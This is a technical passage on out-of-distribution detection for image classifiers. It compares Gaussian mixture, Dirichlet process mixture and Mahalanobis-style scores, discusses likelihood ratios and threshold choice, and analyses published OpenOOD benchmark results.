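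*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm*, part of a library of OOD detectors, documents the score as the negative log-likelihood of a mixture with one covariance per class. The code computes the log-determinants and class weights during fitting but omits both from the score, which is the smallest squared distance divided by $D$. According to a comment, the omitted terms are constant for each class, large scores cause numerical trouble when another library computes the AUROC, and the distance alone preserves the ranking. The last claim is false when covariances differ, as $P$ and $Q$ show. Replacing the full scores with their ranks, rescaled to between 0 and 1, before computing the AUROC would solve the numerical problem without changing the detector.

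Keeping the log-determinant creates a different problem for a detector with one threshold. Suppose a class has 1.5 times the average variance in each of 768 features. A typical member of any class has a squared distance of about 768 from its own class. But the log density of a typical member of this class is 156 lower than in a class with average variance, and the standard deviation within a class is only about 20. A threshold on the raw density would reject nearly all of this class before it rejected members of the others.

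Dividing by the density of a new class removes much of this penalty, because the new class also gives widely scattered points a low density. If the new class has average spread, a typical member of the wide class scores 36 higher than a typical member of an average class, instead of 156 lower. A typical member of a class with half the average variance scores 74 higher, compared with 266 higher under the raw density. The coupled diagonal model leaves a difference of only a few units, because it allows a new class to be as wide or narrow as the known one.

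### Density depends on the coordinates

*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) traces the use of raw likelihood as an OOD score to Christopher Bishop in 1994. This score can fail badly for generative models of images. A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs may assign a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to its own training data.

Poor density estimates are an obvious suspect, but Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the problem would survive a perfect estimate. If an invertible function $f$ changes the coordinates, the density becomes

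$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x) \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x^\top}(x) \right|^{-1},$$

where the last factor corrects for how much $f$ stretches space around $x$. Suppose a positive feature has density $e^{-x}$. The density is 0.78 at $x = 0.25$ and 0.14 at $x = 2$. If we record the logarithm of the feature instead, the density is $x e^{-x}$, which gives 0.19 and 0.27, and the second point now looks more normal than the first. No information has changed.

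Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can alter densities almost without limit. For any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum, there are coordinates in which the density equals that score. In other coordinates, every point has the same density. For any two points, there is even a change of coordinates that swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Training a network to produce exactly Gaussian features would therefore not guarantee that low density identifies out-of-distribution inputs.

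Their pixel example is more concrete. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and nearly all the rest are shades of black. A person would call the white pixels anomalous. But the blacks occupy a region of colour space a thousand times larger than the whites, so the two groups have equal density, and the method flags only a few dark grey pixels that a person would hardly notice. (The paper prints the white share as $1001^{-3}$, but the densities match only for $1/1001$.)

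Changing the scale multiplies both densities at a given point by the same stretching factor, so their ratio does not change. In the example above, dividing by a second density $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-x/2}$ gives ratios of 1.76 and 0.74 on either scale.

For feature-based detectors, this protection is partly theoretical. Whitening and rotation are linear, so they multiply every density by the same constant and cannot reorder inputs even when the score is the density alone. After a nonlinear step, the detector fits new Gaussians to the new features, and these differ from the old Gaussians transformed to the new coordinates. The ratio then changes, which is how scaling feature vectors could alter the results of RMDS. Scaling to unit length is also not invertible, because it discards the length.

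### When common features dominate

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which later inspired RMDS, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found a second reason why likelihood fails. They trained a generative model on Fashion-MNIST clothing images and tested it on handwritten digits. The AUROC was 8.9%, so the model gave most digits a higher likelihood than most clothes. An image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. Black pixels are easy to predict and digits have more of them, so in the total log-likelihood they outweighed the few pixels that show what the object is.

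They saw the same thing in bacterial DNA, where the log-likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C. This share varies between groups of bacteria but is a poor indicator of whether a particular group is new.

To correct for it, they trained a second model of the same design on corrupted copies of the training data, in which they replaced a random 10 to 20% of the positions in most experiments. Corruption destroys the shapes or genetic patterns and leaves the overall statistics roughly alone. If an input splits into independent background and semantic parts, $x_B$ and $x_S$, the log ratio is

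$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} = \log \frac{p_\theta(x_B)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)} + \log \frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)} \approx \log \frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}.$$

The approximation holds if both models describe the background equally well. The AUROC rose from 8.9% to 99.4% on clothes against digits, from 9.5% to 93% on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and from 62.6% to 75.5% on bacteria. The ordinary Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 52.5% on the bacteria, close to chance.

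*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objects that nothing ensures both models capture the background equally well, and that the method adds two settings to tune. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, report that methods trained on perturbed inputs as stand-in outliers fail on certain OOD datasets. Such methods can miss outliers that don't resemble the perturbed inputs.

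An alternative is to keep a single density and flag inputs whose log-likelihood is either too low or too high. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) builds a statistical test on this idea and sets its threshold by resampling. High-dimensional Gaussian data lie in a thin shell, so the centre has the highest density even though the data almost never land there. But if the coordinates are changed so that the data are uniform, every input has the same density and passes the test. Whether an input looks typical also depends on the statistic used, since a vector at the centre of the Gaussian has a length far from typical but entries whose average equals its expected value.

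### What a background assumes

Every score assumes something about the outliers. Thresholding the density alone is equivalent to dividing it by a constant outlier density first, so it assumes that outliers are spread uniformly over the feature space. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that the in-distribution density gives the highest possible AUROC when outliers are uniform. They suspect that a suitable change of coordinates can always make them uniform. Even if that is true, finding those coordinates would require knowing the outlier distribution, which the detector does not have.

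Their experiments suggest that a uniform background is a poor assumption for ordinary ResNet-18 features. On CIFAR-10 near OOD, the raw likelihood of a diagonal Gaussian had an AUROC of 69.2% and that of a Gaussian mixture 62.9%, compared with 89.8% for RMDS. A diffusion model fitted to the same features reached 87.3%, but on ImageNet-200 it fell to 52.2%, while RMDS had 82.6%. RMDS also uses class labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the background, but it does show that a more powerful density model is not a reliable substitute for modeling the background.

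A likelihood ratio gives the best possible ranking when its background density matches the distribution of the real outliers. For a DPMM, the background is the prior predictive density $p_0$, so the score is the best available if new classes resemble the known ones in location and spread and the known classes fit the model. Le Lan and Dinh consider it an advantage of ratio methods that they make this kind of assumption explicit. A DPMM user can plot $p_0$ against the known classes and judge whether a new class would plausibly fall where $p_0$ is high.

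### Student's t tails

Because the class covariances are uncertain, the hierarchical models of Linderman and colleagues have Student's $t$ predictive densities. For the full model the density of a known class is

$$p(x \mid \mathcal{D}_k) \propto |S_k|^{-1/2} \left[ 1 + \frac{(x - \mu_k')^\top S_k^{-1} (x - \mu_k')}{\eta_k} \right]^{-(\eta_k + D)/2}, \qquad S_k = \frac{\kappa_k' + 1}{\kappa_k'\, \eta_k}\, \Psi_k',$$

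with $\eta_k = \nu_k' - D + 1$ degrees of freedom. The constant of proportionality depends on $\eta_k$ and has to stay in when classes have different sizes. The same formula with the prior's own values gives $p_0$. The diagonal model multiplies one-dimensional $t$ densities, one per feature, with $\nu_{0,d} + N_k$ degrees of freedom for a known class and $\nu_{0,d}$ for a new one.

The log density of a Gaussian falls with the square of the distance from its centre, while that of a $t$ distribution eventually falls only with the logarithm of the distance. The table shows how far each log density drops below its value at the centre in one dimension.

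| Distance from the centre, in units of the scale | 5 degrees of freedom | 30 | 1,300 | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 22.7 | 48.2 | 50.0 |

With 1,300 degrees of freedom, the difference is negligible for one feature but may not be for 768 features together. If an input's squared distance grows from 768 to 1,152, its log density falls by 192 under a Gaussian but by 168 under a $t$ with 533 degrees of freedom, which is the number the full model gives a new class when $\nu_0 = 1{,}300$.

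A new class always has heavier tails than a known one. Far from the data, the ratio of a known class's density to the new class's density shrinks like $r^{-N_k}$, where $r$ is the distance and $N_k$ is the number of training points in the known class. The outlier probability therefore approaches 1 in every direction, including those that cancel in RMDS. For example, a diagonal model with $\nu_{0,d} = 12$ might include a class of 5,000 images that has average variance in a direction where the class means agree. A value five standard deviations out in that direction adds nothing to RMDS, but it lowers the log density ratio of the class by about 5.

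Extreme feature values lower the density least in small classes. For a class of five images under the same prior, with $\kappa_{0,d}$ near zero, a feature value five standard deviations out lowers the log density by 7.2, compared with 12.4 for a class of 1,300 images. But uncertainty about the mean also makes the small class's predictive variance 20% larger, which lowers a typical member's log density by about 70 over 768 features. This reduction correctly reflects the greater uncertainty, but a single threshold for all classes will flag many ordinary members of rare classes.

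### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues (2025) argue that feature-based detectors test whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, while the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. Answering the user's question requires $p(\mathrm{OOD} \mid x)$, which by Bayes' rule depends on $p(x \mid \mathrm{OOD})$ as well as on the density of the training data. They conclude that, in general, the density $p(x)$ alone gives no information about $p(\mathrm{OOD} \mid x)$.

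They illustrate this in one dimension with ID data from $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ and OOD data from $\mathcal{N}(2, 1)$. The correct ID density ranks inputs by their distance from zero and reaches an AUROC of 85.5%. A Gaussian centred far to the left is a much worse model of the ID data but a better detector. It gives smaller inputs higher density and reaches 92.1%, the best any score can do here.

The same conflict appears on real features. In a mixture fitted to ImageNet features from a ResNet-50, moving the shared covariance step by step towards the identity matrix lowered the likelihood of in-distribution test images but improved detection of unfamiliar classes throughout.

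Formally, very little of this applies to a DPMM, which contains an explicit hypothesis about $p(x \mid \mathrm{OOD})$ and computes the probability required by the critique. In the one-dimensional example, dividing by the true OOD density would give the optimal AUROC of 92.1% with the correct ID model. But a DPMM does not have the true OOD density. If its new-class density is broad and centred on zero, such as $\mathcal{N}(0, 5)$, the ratio again depends only on the distance from zero, and the AUROC is again 85.5%. The result is no better because the training data contain no information that outliers lie to the right.

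Their feature-selection experiments show how much knowledge of the OOD data can help. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the principal components that worked best for a given OOD dataset raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average over four ImageNet networks, but the best components for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. RMDS, which estimates its background density from ID data alone, improved detection on ResNets but made little difference or worsened it on vision transformers. A new-class density estimated from the same ID data has the same limitation, because it also uses no knowledge of the OOD data.

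Another objection does apply to the DPMM. If the training data has a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat, but equally many dogs and cats overall, a density that tracks breeds makes every dog look a hundred times more unusual than a cat. The DPMM's class weights $N_k/N$ have this effect, lowering a dog's score by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ relative to a cat's. Giving all classes equal weight removes the effect without affecting the rest of the model.

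One could instead train the classifier with an extra class for outliers. Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of outliers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters or mice, which look more like the porcupines. A DPMM needs no example outliers, so its results do not depend on which ones are chosen. It uses the known classes to estimate where others may lie, and two classes would provide very little information for that. Neither approach can work where the network gives a new class the same features as a known one.

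### Choosing the threshold

A threshold needs only ID data:

1. Set aside ID inputs that played no part in training the network, preparing the features or fitting the mixture. Training points fit their own class too well, so a threshold based on them would reject too many new ID inputs.
2. Choose an acceptance rate from what a false alarm costs. At 95%, a system that sees 100,000 ordinary images a day will flag 5,000 of them.
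3. Score the $n$ held-out inputs and use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold, with $k/(n+1)$ as close as possible to the intended rejection rate. For $n = 999$ and 5%, that is the 50th lowest.
4. Count the rejections in each class.
5. Fix the threshold, and only then measure how many OOD inputs pass.

If future ID inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the third step rejects a share $k/(n+1)$ of them on average, whether or not the features are Gaussian. The actual share varies between held-out sets, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points for sets of a thousand inputs and 2.2 for sets of a hundred.

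A threshold that rejects 5% of held-out images overall can still reject 30% of one class. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so if every class had the same 5% rejection rate, a class would have 2.5 rejections on average, and only about one class in 6,000 would have ten or more. A class with ten rejections is therefore worth inspecting. It may be small or heavy-tailed, or it may contain two groups that one Gaussian fits badly.

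A separate threshold for each predicted class would even out the false-alarm rates, but with only 50 images per class, a 5% rate can be estimated only to within about three percentage points. Pooling similar classes gives a steadier estimate. Lowering the threshold for a class with too many false alarms also admits more outliers that resemble it, so it is better to improve the fit for that class where possible.

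### Concentration and calibration

The alternative is to choose the concentration $\alpha$ from a belief about how common new classes are, and to flag an input when its outlier probability exceeds a limit. This is attractive because the limit follows from how bad each kind of error is. If missing an outlier is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the limit should be 10%. A change in the expected rate of outliers also moves the threshold in a known way.

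It works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among inputs with an outlier probability of 30%, about 30% are outliers. That requires the right prior rate, correct densities for the known classes and a new-class density that matches the actual outliers. Linderman and colleagues similarly say that the outlier probabilities can be accurate if the features roughly follow the model. AUROC, the measure in their main comparison, doesn't measure calibration, because applying any increasing function to the score leaves it unchanged.

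Correlated features are enough to make a diagonal model's probabilities poorly calibrated. If the same feature appears twice, the model counts its evidence twice, and odds of 10 to 1 become 100 to 1. Any correlation that remains within a class after whitening and rotation has the same effect, and over hundreds of features it pushes most probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

Held-out ID data cannot fix this either, because they show how often ordinary inputs get a given score but not how often outliers do. They can only rank a score, for example as "lower than 98% of ordinary inputs", which is easy to misread as a 98% chance of being an outlier. If 1% of inputs are outliers and a detector catches 60% of them while accepting 95% of ID inputs, only 11% of the flagged inputs are outliers. Estimating a trustworthy probability requires labelled outliers from actual use, and the estimate holds only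 as long as later outliers resemble them.

The threshold must not be chosen using OOD test data, because the result would then apply only to those data. Suppose the threshold is set just above the highest score among five OOD inputs, so that the measured false positive rate is zero. The next OOD input from the same source still has a one in six chance of scoring higher than all five, and the five scores provide no information about inputs from another source. The same applies to any other setting chosen by looking at the test results, including the background, the number of dimensions and the score itself.

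In 2019, Ren and colleagues tuned their background model on one set of outliers and tested it on another. For the bacteria, they tuned on classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 and tested on later ones, which imitates a laboratory that encounters new species after its software is finished. Tuning this way keeps the test fair, but it helps only as far as future outliers resemble the ones used for tuning, and the feature-selection results on ImageNet suggest that they often will not.

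## How well the detectors do on benchmarks

No covariance structure does best on every dataset. In Linderman and colleagues' OpenOOD experiments, the full model does best on CIFAR-10 and fails on ImageNet. The coupled diagonal model has the best near-OOD result on ImageNet but the worst results of the four mixtures on both CIFAR datasets. Most of the gains over RMDS are about one point of AUROC, so the choice of baseline and preprocessing can decide which method looks better.

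### The OpenOOD results

For each CIFAR dataset, Linderman and colleagues used features from three ResNet-18 networks trained from different random seeds, and they report the mean and standard deviation over the three. For ImageNet-1K they used a single ViT-B-16, so those results have no measure of spread. The softmax baselines use a new linear layer trained on the same features as the mixtures. Their "temperature scaling" divides the logits by 1,000 before the softmax, which makes all the class probabilities close to $1/K$, and the ranking of inputs then depends almost entirely on how far the largest logit is above the average logit.

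Each cell of the table gives near-OOD AUROC, far-OOD AUROC and classification accuracy, in percent. All rows use whitened and rotated features except the one marked "raw", which comes from the paper's appendix.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.36 / 91.80 / 94.93 | 80.33 / 78.88 / 76.19 | 75.80 / 86.30 / 80.90 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.43 / 91.84 / 94.93 | 80.57 / 79.25 / 76.19 | 77.29 / 88.62 / 80.90 |
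| Temperature scaling, raw | 87.65 / 91.16 / 95.01 | 80.71 / 78.95 / 76.91 | 79.98 / 91.95 / 80.94 |
| MDS | 85.41 / 90.15 / 95.04 | 58.86 / 69.29 / 76.10 | 78.97 / 92.57 / 80.41 |
| RMDS | 89.83 / 92.42 / 95.04 | 80.17 / 82.97 / 76.10 | 80.03 / 92.59 / 80.41 |
| Tied DPMM | 89.83 / 92.42 / 95.04 | 80.17 / 82.98 / 76.10 | 79.28 / 92.70 / 80.41 |
| Full DPMM | 90.63 / 93.50 / 94.95 | 79.22 / 81.20 / 76.64 | 70.66 / 86.31 / 76.78 |
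| Diagonal DPMM | 89.14 / 90.86 / 94.76 | 79.22 / 82.88 / 76.07 | 80.60 / 90.85 / 76.54 |
| Coupled diagonal DPMM | 88.30 / 90.70 / 94.76 | 78.05 / 79.29 / 76.04 | 80.98 / 90.72 / 76.52 |

On CIFAR-10, the full model beats RMDS by 0.80 points on near OOD and 1.08 on far OOD. The standard deviations over the three runs are between 0.2 and 0.3 for both methods, so random seeds alone are unlikely to explain the differences. The full model also leads on near OOD with raw features, scoring 90.41 against the tied model's 89.47.

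The full model's lead on far OOD is less secure. Half of it comes from Textures, where the full model scores 94.35 and the tied model 92.20. On raw features, the tied model leads both on Textures, 94.52 to 92.39, and on far OOD as a whole, 93.19 to 92.88. Whitening and rotation should change neither model, so the two-point change on Textures is probably a numerical effect. It is larger than most of the differences between the covariance structures.

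On CIFAR-100, none of the mixtures beats temperature scaling on near OOD, and even plain MSP does slightly better than the best of them. The tied model trails temperature scaling by 0.40 points, several times the run-to-run standard deviation of less than 0.1. The gap comes entirely from the CIFAR-10 images, on which temperature scaling scores 78.87 and the tied model 77.75. On Tiny ImageNet, the tied model is ahead, 82.59 to 82.27. On far OOD, the tied model beats temperature scaling by 3.7 points, but so does RMDS.

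None of the hierarchical models beats RMDS on CIFAR-100, which fits poorly with one of Linderman and colleagues' main conclusions, that these models help especially when there are few training points per class relative to the number of features. CIFAR-100 has the least data by this measure, with about one image per class for every feature, compared with 1.7 for ImageNet and almost ten for CIFAR-10, where the full model does best. The evidence for the conclusion is the two-dimensional simulation, in which the prior was correct by construction.

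They also suggest that the scale and complexity of the ID dataset determine which covariance structure is appropriate. This is hard to test with only three datasets, because the network, the number of classes and the number of images per class change together.

The paper's appendix also lists scores from the OpenOOD leaderboard. SCALE multiplies each feature vector by a factor computed from that vector, then scores the logits. It reaches 80.99 on CIFAR-100 near OOD, higher than any mixture, but only 82.55 on CIFAR-10 near OOD. ReweightOOD, which changes the loss used to train the network, reaches 91.86 on near OOD and 98.05 on far OOD for CIFAR-10, well above the full model, but only 71.27 on near OOD for CIFAR-100. Retraining can evidently improve far-OOD detection by more than any choice of covariance, but it rules out using an existing network as it is.

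### What the coupled model gains on ImageNet

On ImageNet near OOD, the coupled diagonal model beats temperature scaling on raw features by only 1.0 point. The next table shows the two near-OOD datasets separately.

| Method | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, raw | 75.60 | 84.36 |
| RMDS | 72.79 | 87.28 |
| Coupled diagonal DPMM | 74.47 | 87.48 |

The coupled model ranks first on near OOD when results are averaged over SSB-hard and NINCO, but it doesn't clearly beat both RMDS and temperature scaling on either dataset. It beats RMDS mainly on SSB-hard, where temperature scaling does better than both. On NINCO, it beats temperature scaling but is only slightly better than RMDS.

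NINCO is the more trustworthy dataset because its makers removed images of ImageNet classes, whereas SSB-hard still contains some. The coupled model beats RMDS on NINCO by 0.20 points. With NINCO's 5,879 OOD images, the standard error of a single AUROC is at most about 0.4 points. The difference between two scores on the same images has a smaller standard error, but Linderman and colleagues do not report it.

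The ImageNet results don't include an estimate of how much they would vary between training runs. On CIFAR, the near-OOD scores of the mixtures on transformed features had standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.29. If the vision transformer's scores varied by similar amounts, the 0.95-point lead over RMDS on near OOD would be larger than expected from chance. That is a big assumption, because the CIFAR networks have a different architecture and much smaller training sets.

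On far OOD, the coupled model scores 90.72, below the tied model's 92.70. Most of this gap comes from Textures, where the coupled model scores 86.02 and the tied model 89.72. The diagonal model scores nearly as low on Textures, at 86.42, so the scale factor is not the main cause. The full model scores 88.02 there, better than both diagonal models, although it is far worse than them on the other four datasets. This suggests that correlations between features, which the diagonal models ignore, help to detect textures. Preparing the features with PCA raises the coupled model's far-OOD score to 91.34, but the model then loses its near-OOD lead.

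The coupled model also classifies less accurately than the tied model (76.52% compared with 80.41%), which amounts to about 1,900 more mistakes on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. A deployed system can avoid this loss by keeping the network's own classification layer, which is 81.14% accurate, and using the mixture only to detect OOD inputs. The layer and the mixture may then assign an accepted image to different classes.

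### Newer detectors on the same network

The full model's near-OOD score of 70.66 fits Müller and Hein's remark that Gaussian mixtures had so far failed as post-hoc detectors at ImageNet scale. The two diagonal models are counterexamples, at least on near OOD, where they match the best Mahalanobis detectors using a network that was not adapted for them.

*MahaVar* (2026) includes the same ViT-B-16, and its scores for the plain Mahalanobis detector are within 0.05 points of those of Linderman and colleagues on all five OOD datasets. The two papers' scores differ much more on CIFAR. For MSP on CIFAR-10 with MNIST as the OOD data, one reports 97.51 and the other 92.68 with a standard deviation of 1.32. A small gap on CIFAR between detectors scored in different papers is therefore little evidence that one is better.

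MahaVar, the detector that the paper introduces, starts from Mahalanobis++ and adds the variance of an input's squared distances $d_k^2(x)$ to all the class means:

$$S_{\mathrm{MahaVar}}(x) = -\min_k d_k^2(x) + a\, \mathrm{Var}_k\big[d_k^2(x)\big].$$

Suppose one input has squared distances of 6, 30, 30 and 30 to four classes, and another has 6, 12, 14 and 16. Each gets the same ordinary Mahalanobis score because the smallest distance is 6 in both cases. The variances of the distances are 108 and 14, and weighting them by $a = 0.05$ gives scores of −0.6 and −5.3. The second input looks more like an outlier because its nearest class is not much closer than the others.

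The method is motivated by neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's features to gather tightly around class means that are equally far apart. An ID input is then close to one mean and about equally far from all the others, which gives a high variance. A thousand class means can be equally far apart only if there are at least 999 features, and this ViT has 768. The gain over Mahalanobis++ is correspondingly small here, averaging 0.30 points over the five datasets, compared with about 1.2 points on ResNet-50 and on Swin-B, another vision transformer.

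RMDS and the variance term in MahaVar both reduce the Mahalanobis penalty for large deviations. Along a direction where the variance of the class means is $r$ times the variance within classes, RMDS removes a share $1/(1+r)$ of the penalty for a large deviation, and MahaVar removes a share $4ar$. The reduction from RMDS therefore shrinks as $r$ increases, while the reduction from MahaVar grows.

| Variance ratio $r$ | Removed by RMDS | Removed by MahaVar, $a = 0.07$ |
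|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 7% |
| 1 | 50% | 28% |
| 3 | 25% | 84% |

MahaVar still responds to deviations in the directions that cancel in RMDS and in the tied model with the between-class prior. The penalty is weakest along the directions that best separate the classes.

The comparison on ViT-B-16 also includes two detectors that combine features with logits. ViM adds a logit that measures how far an input's features lie outside the main directions of the training data. CADRef (2025) measures how much an input's features differ from the average for its predicted class and adjusts the result with a score based on the logits. The table gives AUROC in percent.

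| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | Near OOD | Far OOD | All five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled diagonal DPMM | 74.47 | 87.48 | 80.98 | 90.72 | 86.82 |
| Tied DPMM | 71.80 | 86.76 | 79.28 | 92.70 | 87.34 |
| RMDS | 72.79 | 87.28 | 80.03 | 92.59 | 87.57 |
| Temperature scaling, raw | 75.60 | 84.36 | 79.98 | 91.95 | 87.16 |
| ViM | 69.33 | 84.58 | 76.96 | 92.71 | 86.41 |
| CADRef | 71.02 | 85.14 | 78.08 | 92.26 | 86.59 |
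| Mahalanobis++ | 72.51 | 87.19 | 79.85 | 93.27 | 87.90 |
| MahaVar | 73.06 | 87.54 | 80.30 | 93.47 | 88.20 |

The coupled model still has the highest near-OOD average, but MahaVar is slightly ahead on NINCO and 2.8 points ahead on far OOD. Over all five datasets, the coupled model is behind RMDS and even temperature scaling on raw features. A user who expects only near-OOD inputs could still prefer the coupled model, but for a mix of near and far inputs, Mahalanobis++ is simpler and better on this network.

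The conditions were not quite equal, because MahaVar's weight $a$ was tuned on OpenImage-O validation images, which are OOD data that the mixtures did not use. The exact value matters little, since any weight from 0.05 to 0.1 gives almost the same validation AUROC on this network. A version without the weight did about as well as the original on ResNet-50.

The Mahalanobis++ scores also come from a modified version of that detector. The experiments add 0.001 to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix to keep the inverse stable. Müller and Hein's formula has no such term. The addition is tiny for raw features, but for vectors of length 1 it is nearly as large as the average variance per feature, or larger, so the detector relies less on directions with little variance.

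The softmax baseline, MSP, is unusually strong in the experiments of Linderman and colleagues. On ImageNet near OOD, it scores 73.56 with the network's original classification layer and 78.26 with their newly trained layer and raw features. The original confidences may be less informative because the network was trained on blended images with softened labels. Retraining one linear layer takes little compute, and anyone who has stored the features to fit a mixture can do it.

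### Limits of the comparison

Linderman and colleagues report only AUROC, so it is unknown whether the coupled model's extra point of near-OOD AUROC also lowers FPR95. A small gain in AUROC does not necessarily reduce the number of OOD inputs that pass a fixed threshold. On this same ViT-B-16, the average AUROC rises from 87.10 for the plain Mahalanobis score to 87.90 for Mahalanobis++ and 88.20 for MahaVar. Their average FPR95 is 48.42%, 48.90% and 48.45% respectively, so the three detectors miss almost the same share of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

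The choice of network has a much larger effect than the choice of covariance. On ResNet-50, the plain Mahalanobis score has an average AUROC of 66.54 over the same five datasets, more than 20 points below its result on the ViT. Since the tied model is closely related to this score, its good ImageNet results may not carry over to a ResNet. Across the 44 ImageNet models of Müller and Hein, the average FPR95 of RMDS ranges from 21.1% to 90.2%. Mahalanobis++ has the lowest FPR95 of all the methods on 30 of those models, which is much broader evidence than the mixtures have from one network.

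The ranking of methods also changes with the network. AdaSCALE (2026) and LTS (2025), which rescale activations or logits, average AUROCs of about 90 on ResNet-50, ahead of MahaVar at 88.24, but about 80 or lower on ViT-B-16. *MahaVar* leaves out two other detectors from 2026, Catalyst and DAVIS, because they work on the feature maps just before a network averages them over all image positions, and a standard vision transformer has no such step.

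A detector that scores well on natural OOD images can still fail on deliberately altered inputs, as Stanislav Fort showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Powerful Near Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022).

### Choosing a covariance structure without OOD data

A user has to choose a mixture before seeing any OOD inputs, so cannot pick the best one in each column of the OpenOOD table with hindsight. Across the six near and far averages, the tied model is at most 1.7 points behind the best of the four mixtures. The largest gap is 2.6 points for the diagonal model, 3.7 for the coupled model and 10.3 for the full model. RMDS is never more than 1.1 points behind the best mixture. These results favour a shared covariance as the default, although they come from only three datasets.

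Classification accuracy on ID data does not help in choosing a mixture for near-OOD detection, because the most accurate mixture does not have the best near-OOD score on any of the three datasets.

The marginal likelihood is a more principled candidate, because EM already maximises it to set the prior strengths. Linderman and colleagues derive it for the full, diagonal and coupled models but don't use it to choose between them. For such a comparison, all the models must use the same features with the same directions dropped, because rescaling the features changes every density. The formulas must also include the same constants. For $N$ training images, each log marginal likelihood contains the term $-\tfrac{ND}{2}\log 2\pi$, but this term appears with a plus sign in the paper's formula for the coupled model. The error doesn't affect that model's fit, but in a comparison on ImageNet it would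 wrongly raise the model's log marginal likelihood by about 1.8 billion.

Even when computed correctly, the marginal likelihood measures something different from OOD detection. For the images $x_1, \dots, x_{N_k}$ of one class, it splits into a series of predictions:

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}_k) = \log p_0(x_1) + \sum_{n=2}^{N_k} \log p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}).$$

Only the first term for each class tests the density for a new class. On ImageNet that is 1,000 of 1.28 million terms, although the DPMM score depends on this density for every input. Many of the other terms predict an image from only a few earlier ones, so the total is also higher for models that learn quickly from little data, even though the finished detector has about 1,300 images per class.

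Comparing models by the density of held-out ID images avoids this last problem. One would fit each model to most of the training images and compare the average log predictive density of the rest under their true classes. This is a good test of how well a model describes the known classes, but it does not test the new-class density. It can also favor the worse detector. In an experiment by Li and colleagues on ResNet-50 features, a change to the shared covariance lowered the held-out likelihood but improved detection. Neither Linderman and colleagues nor Janiak and colleagues tested marginal likelihood or held-out density as a way to choose between covariance structures.

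The nearest precedent is a rule from Janiak and colleagues that uses only the geometry of ID features to choose how strongly to normalise feature lengths. On each of the five OOD datasets, it came closer to the best possible FPR95 than always using raw features or always scaling them to unit length. ID data can therefore guide some decisions about a detector. But the average gain was small, and all the detector versions it chose between had one shared covariance.

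Another option is to hide some of the known classes and use them as stand-ins for new ones:

1. Pick 100 of the 1,000 training classes at random and remove them.
2. Prepare the features and fit every candidate model using only the other 900 classes.
3. Score held-out images from the 900 classes as ID and images from the 100 hidden classes as OOD.
4. Repeat with other random choices and compare the average AUROC of the candidates.

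Holding out some classes from training tests the whole score, including the new-class density, and needs no outside data. Dundar and colleagues evaluated their bacterial detector similarly, by removing four serovars from the training set. The hidden classes would mostly resemble the remaining ones, so the test mainly measures near-OOD detection and gives little information about how the detector handles textures or broken sensors.

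The test is also biased when the network has already been trained on the hidden classes. The network learned to separate them from the other classes, so they are easier to detect than classes that were not in its training data. Their means also differ from the known means along the same directions in which the known means differ from each other. RMDS and the tied model with the between-class prior assume this about any new class, so the test may favour those two detectors. Retraining the network without the hidden classes would remove the bias, but would require a separate training run for each random choice of classes.
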